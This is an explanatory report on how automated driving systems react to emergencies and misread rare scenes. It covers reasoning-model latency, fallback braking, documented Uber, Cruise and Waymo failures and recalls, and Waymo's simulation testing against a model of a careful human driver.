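*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests a reasoning model for a similar gap between seeing and acting. The model drove 24 reconstructed scenes both with an obstacle and with only that obstacle removed. Adding the obstacle raised the rate of front collisions from about one in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the model drove cleanly without the obstacle, 13 ended in a collision when it was present. These results cover one model, not the whole class, but they show why a correct description of a hazard is weak evidence that the car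 will avoid it.

Newer models do better on some measures. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, scored 1.50 in closed-loop simulation, about twice the first generation's 0.73. The Alpamayo-R1 paper defines this score as the average number of kilometres driven before the car leaves the road or has a close encounter. A distance of 1.5 km is short, but the scenes are much harder than ordinary driving.

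### Whether the slow part can act in time

Reasoning in words takes time because the model generates the words one fragment at a time. Alpamayo-R1 takes 29 ms to produce a path without reasoning and 99 ms with it. In the extra 70 ms, it generates about 40 fragments. At that rate, an explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 s, during which a car at 30 mph would travel more than 9 m. NVIDIA measured these times on a powerful workstation processor. NVIDIA describes the published models as teacher models that run in data centres, which developers use to train smaller versions for the car.

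Other models are much slower. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists published decision times for several driving models, and *DrivingBench* (2026) measured how long general-purpose models took between commands when they drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they worked. The hardware differs between rows of the table, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Time per decision | Distance covered at 30 mph |
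|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT, fast part reusing earlier reasoning | 0.04 s | 0.5 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with reasoning | 0.10 s | 1.3 m |
| SWIFT, fast part without the scorer | 0.11 s | 1.5 m |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | 6 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.1 s | 14 m |
| OpenAI's Astra in DrivingBench | 4.9 s | 66 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 141 m |
| Anthropic's Fable in DrivingBench | 22.2 s | 297 m |

A planner that chooses the right manoeuvre can still crash if it acts too late. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a simulated case in which its own system and SimLingo both decided to slow down behind a vehicle blocking the lane, but SimLingo slowed too late and crashed. *SteerVLA* selected this case, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it happens.

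Many developers now run a slow model and a fast model side by side. In SWIFT, the slow model takes almost a second to process the camera history, while the fast model makes a new decision every tenth of a second using the latest images. The slow model's information is between 1.0 and 1.9 s old when the fast model uses it, and a car at 30 mph moves 13 to 25 m in that time. To compensate, Wang and colleagues train the slow model to anticipate the next two seconds.

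SWIFT succeeded in 88% of simulated emergency-braking tests. When the researchers hid the latest images from the fast part, the rate fell to 62%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network had been trained to rely on those images, but the result fits the idea that old information is a poor basis for an emergency stop. Across all 220 routes, which included ordinary manoeuvres, SWIFT succeeded only 56% of the time.

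The standard version of that benchmark pauses the simulated world while the main model decides, so slow decisions carry no penalty. Wang and colleagues list a rival system that succeeded in 80% of the emergency-braking tests but took 2.5 s per decision. At 30 mph on a real street, a car using that system would travel 33 m before it began to brake.

Fast control alone doesn't produce good judgement. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) attached a fast driving network to a slow language model and raised the share of each route completed from 37% to 94%. But collisions with vehicles also rose, from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre. Without the fast network, the system often failed before it met much traffic, but Li and colleagues think that explains only part of the increase. The combined system got further through traffic that it had not learned to handle safely.

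Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, weak at spatial reasoning. The company uses its fast component for instant reactions. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives cycle times or results for rare scenes, so outsiders can't tell how quickly its slow component contributes.

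A slow model with a delay of one or two seconds can't help when a child runs out 20 m ahead, but it can help when the scene has been visible for longer. The woman with the bicycle was in view for 4.5 s, enough time for a slow model to recognize that she might cross and for the planner to reduce speed. A slow model may therefore help most by getting the car to slow down before an emergency begins.

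### Emergency braking and fallback stops

Any planner can make mistakes, so many designs add a separate layer that can overrule it. Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that risk a collision. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion*, NVIDIA runs a more traditional safety system in parallel with its end-to-end system. Wayve has described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, though Understanding AI could find few details of how it works.

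A simpler layer, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, brakes when a collision is imminent, whatever the planner is doing. For a stationary obstacle, braking can prevent the crash only if it begins at a time to collision of at least *v*/(2*a*), where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration. At 7 m/s², that is 0.96 s at 30 mph and 2.1 s at 67 mph. Braking that begins later can only reduce the impact speed. If the layer intervenes much earlier, it will often brake for things the planner was about to avoid.

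The planner and the safety layer can also interfere with each other. If the planner has started to swerve because it is too late to stop, full braking by the safety layer may leave the tyres too little grip to finish the swerve. The safety layer therefore needs to take the planner's path into account, which makes the layer less independent.

Independence matters because a safety layer that relies on the planner's object list will repeat any errors in it. If the sensing software has labelled a woman as a signpost, a check that uses that label won't flag a path past her as unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems for detecting each object, so that a single error can't cause both to miss it.

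Fallback stops are for other kinds of problem, such as a failed sensor, flooding, or a scene the system can't interpret. In its standard, SAE International calls the aim a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip shouldn't continue. A Level 4 system must reach it without human help, perhaps by pulling over, or by stopping in its lane if there is nowhere better.

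These stops are too slow for a traffic conflict. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 mph takes 6.7 s and 45 m, and from 67 mph it takes 15 s and 225 m. The car also needs a usable path for that whole distance and may have to follow it with damaged sensors, so a cautious system prepares that path before anything fails.

A stopped car can be a hazard. On a fast road, drivers approaching from behind may respond too late, as in Green's tanker collision. In a city, the car may block a fire engine. The system therefore also has to judge whether the surroundings make stopping a good default.

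### Where machines have the edge

Automated systems have advantages in the first moments of a conflict. Their sensors can cover every direction at once, and the systems don't get distracted or drowsy. Radar measures closing speed directly, so it has no looming threshold, and Waymo notes that it works through heavy rain, fog and dust. At 30 mph, a car that responds in 0.3 s travels 16 m less before responding than one that takes 1.5 s.

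These advantages help most when the danger is obvious, such as a pedestrian already in the lane or a car braking hard ahead. In those cases the system only has to recognize that something solid is in its way. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave Understanding AI the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter.

Accurate sensors help less when the meaning of a scene is unclear. Lidar can locate a man with a raised arm to within a few centimetres, but it can't show what he means by the gesture, and no sensor can measure whether a drifting driver is about to steer back.

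A fast system also acts on its mistakes sooner. If it misidentifies a plastic bag as a child, it may brake at full force before a slower driver would have done anything. Its half-second response time doesn't help when it makes the opposite mistake, because it never starts to respond to the child.

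## How automated drivers misread rare and ambiguous scenes

An automated driving system can fail at any of the four steps. Investigators can often tell which one failed because the car records what its software calculated at each moment. In most of the best-documented failures, the sensors had detected what mattered, and the error came later.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was not watching the road. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published a timeline of the software's output.

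| Time before impact | Speed | Output of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects her; label "vehicle" |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Lidar detects her; label "other", predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Label "vehicle", predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Label "bicycle", predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
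| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Label "other", partly in the car's path; planner prepares to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer round her |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Car begins a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted she would cross. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her speed and treated her as stationary. When it kept a label long enough to calculate her speed, it predicted she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

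A system that kept her past positions could have measured her movement and detected the danger without classifying her. At a normal walking pace, a person moves 1.4 m sideways every second, far more than the 10 cm measuring error in the earlier tracking example.

The car had enough time to stop when the radar detected her about 110 m away. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 34 m, so it could have begun responding as late as 1.7 s before impact and still stopped.

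By 1.2 s before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision, though full braking at once would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. It had also set the software to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision altogether, and otherwise to slow the car gently and alert the operator. Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object.

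### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence for Cruise and found that the collision software had classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact. According to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*, California then suspended Cruise's licence, and the company eventually paused all its robotaxi operations.

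The robotaxi had very little time to avoid the first impact. The dragging was a different kind of failure, because a stationary car can stay where it is indefinitely. Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor side impact, but it is very dangerous when someone may be under the car. A driver who has just hit a person knows that the person must be nearby, even if no longer visible, and that is reason enough not to move the car.

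### Towed trucks, poles and gates

Most of what outsiders know about later failures comes from Waymo's recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles, even if the fix is a software update the company installs itself. The reports usually include the company's own account of what went wrong.

Waymo issued its first recall in early 2024, after two collisions with the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. Engadget reports that the software mispredicted the pickup's movements because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Most vehicles move roughly in the direction they face, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck whichever way it faces.

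A few months later, an empty Waymo hit a telephone pole in an alley at 8 mph. The software had given the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would do, and it had not accounted for the alley's hard edge. Better sensors would not have corrected the mistake, because the planner was using the wrong score to compare paths.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo acknowledged 16 such collisions between 2022 and the end of 2024, none of which caused injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* quotes NHTSA's view that some involved objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

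### Stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes one case in which a car came from a side street to the right of a bus. It passed in front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, then turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side.

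The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo's self-driving cars passing stopped school buses. In one case, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company designs its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this software, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

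The car detected the bus and at first responded correctly. But the software sometimes treated the stationary bus as waiting for the robotaxi, when it was waiting for children.

The August release cannot explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases there since May, so any that occurred before the release had another cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such passes, which also implies that some had happened earlier.

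### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

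Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle but does little good in deep water. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 5 to driving slowly through shallow water, 1,000 to driving slowly through deep water, and 50 to stopping, whatever the depth. To minimize the expected penalty, it should stop if the chance of deep water is above about 4.5%. If engineers raised the penalty for stopping to 200 because stopping on a fast road might cause a rear-end crash, the car would stop only if that chance were above about 20%. These numbers are invented, but a trade-off of this kind could explain why the recall concerns higher-speed roads.

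### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to the system failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

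The two causes need different remedies. A system that fails to recognize a closure may treat the cones as separate obstacles with room to drive between them, whereas people see the row as a wall. Better recognition would fix that, but it would not help a planner that recognizes the closure and still scores the closed lane as safer than the open one. Waymo changed both parts of the software and also made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone.

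In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade says that on a ride in May, the car passed construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and sped up instead of slowing down.

### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It correctly recognized an officer's signal to stop and did so. While it waited, passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors. Once the road in front was clear, the car moved off, although the officer had not waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The fullest account is Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on Waymo's recall filing.

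A federal crash report from Austin that month probably describes the same crash, though the published copy omits the day. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the westbound Waymo stopped at an intersection under police control and moved off after the cross traffic cleared. A southbound car then entered the intersection at an officer's direction. The Waymo, moving at 8 mph, slowed to yield, but the cars' front corners collided. Nobody reported an injury.

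If this is the same crash, the planner may have misinterpreted the gap in traffic. At an ordinary junction, a gap means it may be safe to go, but when an officer is directing traffic, it can mean the officer has held one stream so that another can move. The Waymo's sensors could measure the gap accurately, but the planner could interpret it correctly only if it still took the officer's signal into account.

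To do so, the planner has to store the signal separately from the current view of the officer. It must record that someone with authority told traffic in this lane to stop, and what would end that instruction. A wave from the same officer or a colleague would end it, as would good evidence that the police had left and the normal signals applied again. The instruction would still apply if a lorry passed in front of the officer.

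This can be put in terms of probability. Let *p* be the probability that the instruction to stop still applies. While a lorry hides the officer, the sensors receive the same data whatever the officer is doing behind it, so the view gives no reason to change *p*. The only reason to lower it is that the officer may have waved the car on unseen. If this happens at random, after 30 s on average, then after *t* seconds without a view of the officer

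*p* = e^(−*t*/30)

After 3 s, *p* is still 0.90, and after 10 s it is 0.72. Suppose we rate the harm of driving off against the signal at 1,000 and the harm of waiting a little longer at 10. The car should then go only if *p* is below 1%, and *p* would take 138 s to fall that far. The car would rarely have to wait that long, because passing traffic usually clears in a few seconds and the car can then look for the officer again. If the officer has gone, it can ask a remote assistant for help.

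A planner that uses only the latest view has no record of the officer, so it has no reason to wait. As a second safeguard, the planner could have allowed for road users who might be hidden, as some planners do at blind corners, since a car could have been behind the obstruction. This would only have made the Waymo enter more cautiously, and it should not have entered at all.

The automated system in Tempe also lost information that it needed and had already received. It discarded Herzberg's past positions when it changed her label, much as the car in this case stopped responding to an instruction when its view was interrupted.

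### Time available in each case

The Waymo probably had too little time to stop in the last moments before the 8 May collision, but only because it had already driven off. Several of these failures would look like slow reactions if we judged them by the final second alone.

| Case | What went wrong | Time available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Prediction of a crossing pedestrian | 5.6 s from first detection |
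| Cruise, first impact | Another car threw a pedestrian into its path | Very little |
| Cruise, dragging | Interpretation of the impact | As long as needed, once stopped |
| School buses | Explanation of why the bus was waiting | As long as needed, once stopped |
| Flooded lane | Choice to slow instead of stop | Enough to slow down |
| Construction zones | Recognition of the closure, or priorities | Closure signs ahead in at least the Phoenix cases |
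| Officer's signal | Memory of an instruction | As long as needed, once stopped |

The first Cruise impact is the only case in which the automated driver clearly had too little time from the start. The Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, seems closer to it than the other later cases do. In most of the remaining cases, quicker sensors or brakes would have changed little.

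### Whether the fixes held

Waymo installed its school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But on 1 December another Waymo had passed a bus in Austin while students were getting on. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025), the school district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

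Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating a further case from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

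Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of progress, but schools are closed for part of that period, and citations count only the passes that somebody reported and the police acted on. The November 2025 fix did not end the problem, though later changes may have reduced it.

Waymo's freeway fix also failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes. The company began updating its software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to Tiền Phong, on 6 November Waymo restricted where the cars could operate, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. The total was 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with at least 13 in the 38 days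 from 11 April to 18 May. Determining whether the rate per mile fell would require the freeway mileage for each period.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited two incidents in particular. On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

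The DMV said the latest incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, according to CBS News. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the problem. Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, though it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, one over how they handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they respond to officers' signals. For now, Waymo is dealing with the closed-lane fault by keeping its vehicles off freeways. It completed the update for officers' signals on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), that update began in mid-September, four months after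 the crash. It is too early to judge whether the update works, because Waymo has linked only one collision to the fault and a few months without another would be weak evidence.

Waymo likewise first responded to flooding by avoiding it, keeping its cars away from risky roads in bad weather. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it noted that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy. CBS News reports that in May, with those limits already in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

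None of the 2026 recalls concerns towed trucks, poles or gates. This fits the idea that engineers find it easier to correct how a car handles a particular kind of object than how it interprets a closure or an instruction. But this is weak evidence, because an occasional collision with a gate might not lead to a new recall.

### The dispute over causal understanding

Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that the AI in self-driving cars does not understand the situation, its context or unobserved factors that a person would consider. On this view, the software has learned which patterns tend to occur together but not what causes them, so it should fail whenever an unusual cause breaks the usual pattern.

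The towed truck fits this argument well. The software seems to have relied on the direction a vehicle faces, which usually predicts where it will go. Someone who understood what the tow truck was doing would not have needed another example to predict the towed truck's path.

Hogan discusses the police roadblock on Interstate 280 in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* and argues that driving is a social activity in which people often create temporary rules for one another. Hogan found such a roadblock confusing the first time, but an officer zigzagging across the lanes with lights flashing obviously did not want to be overtaken, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind.

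The school bus cases don't easily fit the simple claim that the systems lack causal understanding. By Waymo's account, the system used something close to causal reasoning: the car was holding up the bus, so moving the car would let the bus go. The system represented how its own action would affect another vehicle, but it had the wrong cause for the delay. A person could make the same kind of mistake, but probably not after seeing the stop arm.

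Many of the failures have simpler explanations, such as missing data. A network may have few or no examples of police holding back freeway traffic. But a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the school-bus failures, because Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week by late 2025 and school buses stop on city streets every school day. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described an early school-bus incident as an "edge case", meaning a rare situation at the limits of what the system can handle, and said that freeways have different ones.

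Wrong priorities explain the school bus failures better than a lack of understanding does. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus, which addresses the fault without teaching the car anything about children. Wrong priorities may also explain the errors in the flooded lane and some of the construction zones, while the errors with the officer's signal and the changing labels in Tempe look like failures of memory. Engineers can also address such failures without adding understanding, for example by making a program keep an officer's instruction for longer without making it understand why officers direct traffic.

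Cummings could reply that people do not need a separate correction for each case. A driver who understands that an officer is controlling a junction knows that the instruction still applies when a lorry blocks the view, and that a firefighter or road worker can direct traffic in the same way. If engineers have to add these cases one at a time, the system may lack this general understanding, even though each fault has a simpler explanation. The failure of several fixes supports this view, but they could also have failed because Waymo diagnosed the faults incompletely.

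Waymo also says that a car can avoid hitting people without interpreting everything correctly. In its school-bus recall report, the company noted that the sensors and collision-avoidance functions still worked while the cars passed the buses, and that no collisions occurred. It told Fox Business that, according to its records, the cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present. As a general description, this is hard to reconcile with the Austin case, in which a student was still in the road.

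How well collision avoidance can compensate for breaking the school bus rule depends on the car's speed. If a child steps out from in front of a bus, 2 m ahead of a car that responds in 0.3 s, the car can stop in time from 5 mph but not from 10 mph. The rule protects children whom a driver cannot yet see, so a record without collisions doesn't show that breaking it is safe.

The recalls can't settle the dispute, because engineers wrote them to describe faults rather than test theories. A better test would keep a scene's appearance almost the same and change its cause. For example, a passing lorry could hide an officer from two identical cars. In the first run, the officer would stay behind the lorry. In the second, the car would briefly see the officer walk away and the traffic lights come back on. A system that represented the cause of its instruction should wait in the first run and follow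 the lights in the second, even with unfamiliar uniforms and junctions. A system that had only learned to wait for a fixed time after losing sight of an officer would do the same in both.

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA told Waymo to explain the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation involving a school bus, and to supply video showing the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. NHTSA also asked what role remote assistants play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and people might have been involved in some of the errors.

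### How often people make the same mistakes

Human drivers illegally passed stopped school buses more than 40 million times in a single American school year, according to an estimate by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which surveys bus drivers. People also drive into dangerous floodwater, and the US National Weather Service says more than half of flood-related drownings happen this way.

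These totals don't show whether people or robotaxis do better, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison needs each group's violations per hundred stopped buses encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus. Neither Peña's claim that Waymo outperformed people nor the 2025 recall report includes that figure. The report mentions that Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers, but it doesn't give them.

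There is even less evidence for the other scenes. Hogan's account of the freeway is one driver's recollection, and nobody seems to have measured how often people drive off after losing sight of an officer. A driver might well drive off after a long wait, especially if the cars alongside began to move.

Even if robotaxis made these mistakes less often than people do, they would make them in a different pattern. Human errors are mostly independent, so one driver's misreading of a row of cones is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. Waymo's August 2025 release put the same school-bus fault into about 3,000 cars, and seven of its cars entered construction lanes on a single day in May 2026. In April 2026, a malfunction also left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web (2026). A shared fault can affect a whole fleet before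 anyone finds it, though one good update can also correct every car within days.

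## Testing automated drivers against a model of a careful human

New software can reach thousands of robotaxis within days, so developers need to know how it handles emergencies before they release it. Real crashes are too rare to show this in time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, cite an estimate that American drivers have one police-reported crash for every half a million miles. Developers therefore test the software in simulated emergencies.

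No driver could avoid a collision in some emergencies, so a count of simulated collisions isn't enough to judge an automated driver. The developer also needs to test a reference driver, a computer model of a careful, competent human, in the same scenarios. If the reference driver stops in time and the automated driver doesn't, the software needs work.

Waymo (2022) reports using such comparisons to help decide when a service can start without anyone behind the wheel, and to check later software releases. The reference driver in its published tests, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk or sleepy and never looks away. Nobody drives like this all the time, because everybody sometimes glances at a mirror or a phone. NIEON's response time in rear-end conflicts comes from Engström and colleagues' ramp-up formula, and Waymo has fitted similar formulas to other kinds of conflict.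 Once NIEON responds, it takes just under 0.3 s to reach full braking of 8.3 m/s².

### Choosing the scenarios

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that Waymo ran before it started driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The company used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers based the scenarios on crash records, recordings of everyday driving and Waymo's own test drives. For dense city streets, they added scenes such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd or somebody jumping off the back of a double-parked truck.

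Every scenario in the test begins with another road user doing something surprising. The test leaves out dangers that the automated car creates itself, so a car could pass it and still drive past stopped school buses or into floodwater. Waymo looks for such faults with other methods, including simulations of ordinary driving.

The tests also can't distinguish a weak driver from a strong one if most scenarios are so easy that both avoid nearly every collision, or so hard that both fail. Waymo's engineers therefore make NIEON react faster or slower and check whether its collision rate changes. Where it doesn't, they add scenarios. This ensures that the tests can distinguish drivers who react quickly from those who react slowly, and reaction speed is the clearest advantage machines have. The tests may still fail to distinguish a driver who interprets an ambiguous scene well from one who interprets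 it badly.

No scenario library covers every kind of conflict. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on an event in which a test driver had taken over from the automated system and another road user had started the conflict. A quarter of them (106) had no counterpart among the existing scenarios, which is a large share to discover so late. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing types to its library.

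### Rebuilding them in simulation

Most scenarios start on a closed track, where staff act out a near miss with real vehicles or mannequins while a Waymo car records it. Engineers can then move the other vehicles in the recording or change their speeds to make the conflict more urgent. When a scenario is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate the sensor data by computer.

A simulation overstates how well the car performs if the simulated sensors are more accurate than the real ones or the simulated computer is faster. To avoid making the computer too fast, Waymo gives each part of the simulated software a processing time that the real part stays under 95% of the time on the road. The parts would rarely all be that slow at once, so the simulated car should react a little more slowly than the real one.

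Before each new service, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulation passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does. This check is useful, but it works only with soft targets that a car can safely hit, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, so it is much weaker evidence about the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

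### Running both drivers

Waymo runs NIEON through each scenario three ways (braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right) and counts only the best result. A person has to choose one without knowing how the scene will end, so this rule makes NIEON harder to beat.

NIEON also starts the conflict at the Waymo car's speed and position, so it benefits if the Waymo car approached slowly and is also going too fast if the Waymo car was. The test therefore compares only what the two drivers do in the last moments, and an unwise approach speed cannot count against the automated driver.

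Small changes in timing can decide the result. Engineers can make NIEON stricter by lowering the fixed part of its response time, and Waymo uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. Kusano and colleagues don't give either value. Someone also has to mark when the scene becomes surprising. If that mark is 0.2 s late, NIEON travels another 2.7 m at 30 mph before it brakes.

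### Comparing the results

Waymo counts collisions and, separately, collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury. The threshold for substantial risk is 5% in a crash between vehicles, 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The automated driver has to do at least as well as NIEON on both counts within each group, so good results with cyclists can't make up for bad results with crossing cars. It may still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios.

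Waymo reports that its software met this standard for San Francisco and Phoenix but does not give the collision totals for the groups. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on real roads, so even the full totals would not predict a crash rate.

The count also includes only crashes from the original conflict. If the car brakes so hard that a van hits it from behind, or swerves into a lane where another vehicle hits it, the test doesn't count that crash. A driver that reacts violently to everything could therefore score better than it should.

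Collision counts can be hard to interpret. In scenes with a pedestrian crossing ahead, one Waymo software release braked earlier and harder than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by, but the new release hit the simulated pedestrians more often. Waymo's reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the release still met the standard. The change also altered the results for NIEON, the benchmark, because NIEON starts from whatever the tested car was doing.

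### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

The best-documented comparison uses real crashes. Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing that Waymo would use the results. The researchers then removed crashes that didn't suit the Waymo car or its operating area, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

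In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the road user whose surprising action had started the conflict. It avoided all 52 crashes by not doing what that person had done. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. In three of these, another vehicle hit it from behind, which it could not prevent. In 20, it avoided the crash without an urgent manoeuvre. The remaining 16 became emergencies, and only these tested the Waymo car against NIEON.

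The Waymo car avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the Waymo car cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. Both avoided every collision with a pedestrian, a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle. All the remaining collisions involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to respond when the vehicles collided.

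A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. If the drivers had been equally good, there would still have been a one in four chance of the Waymo car doing better in both of the conflicts where only one of them collided. The injury estimates are more persuasive, because the Waymo car did better in all six conflicts in which either driver collided. Scanlon and colleagues attribute this mainly to its earlier responses. But all six conflicts were left turns in one suburb, and the study used a single estimate of NIEON's response time in each. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* presents the study as a demonstration of a method, not as a proposal for exactly how good an automated driver should be.

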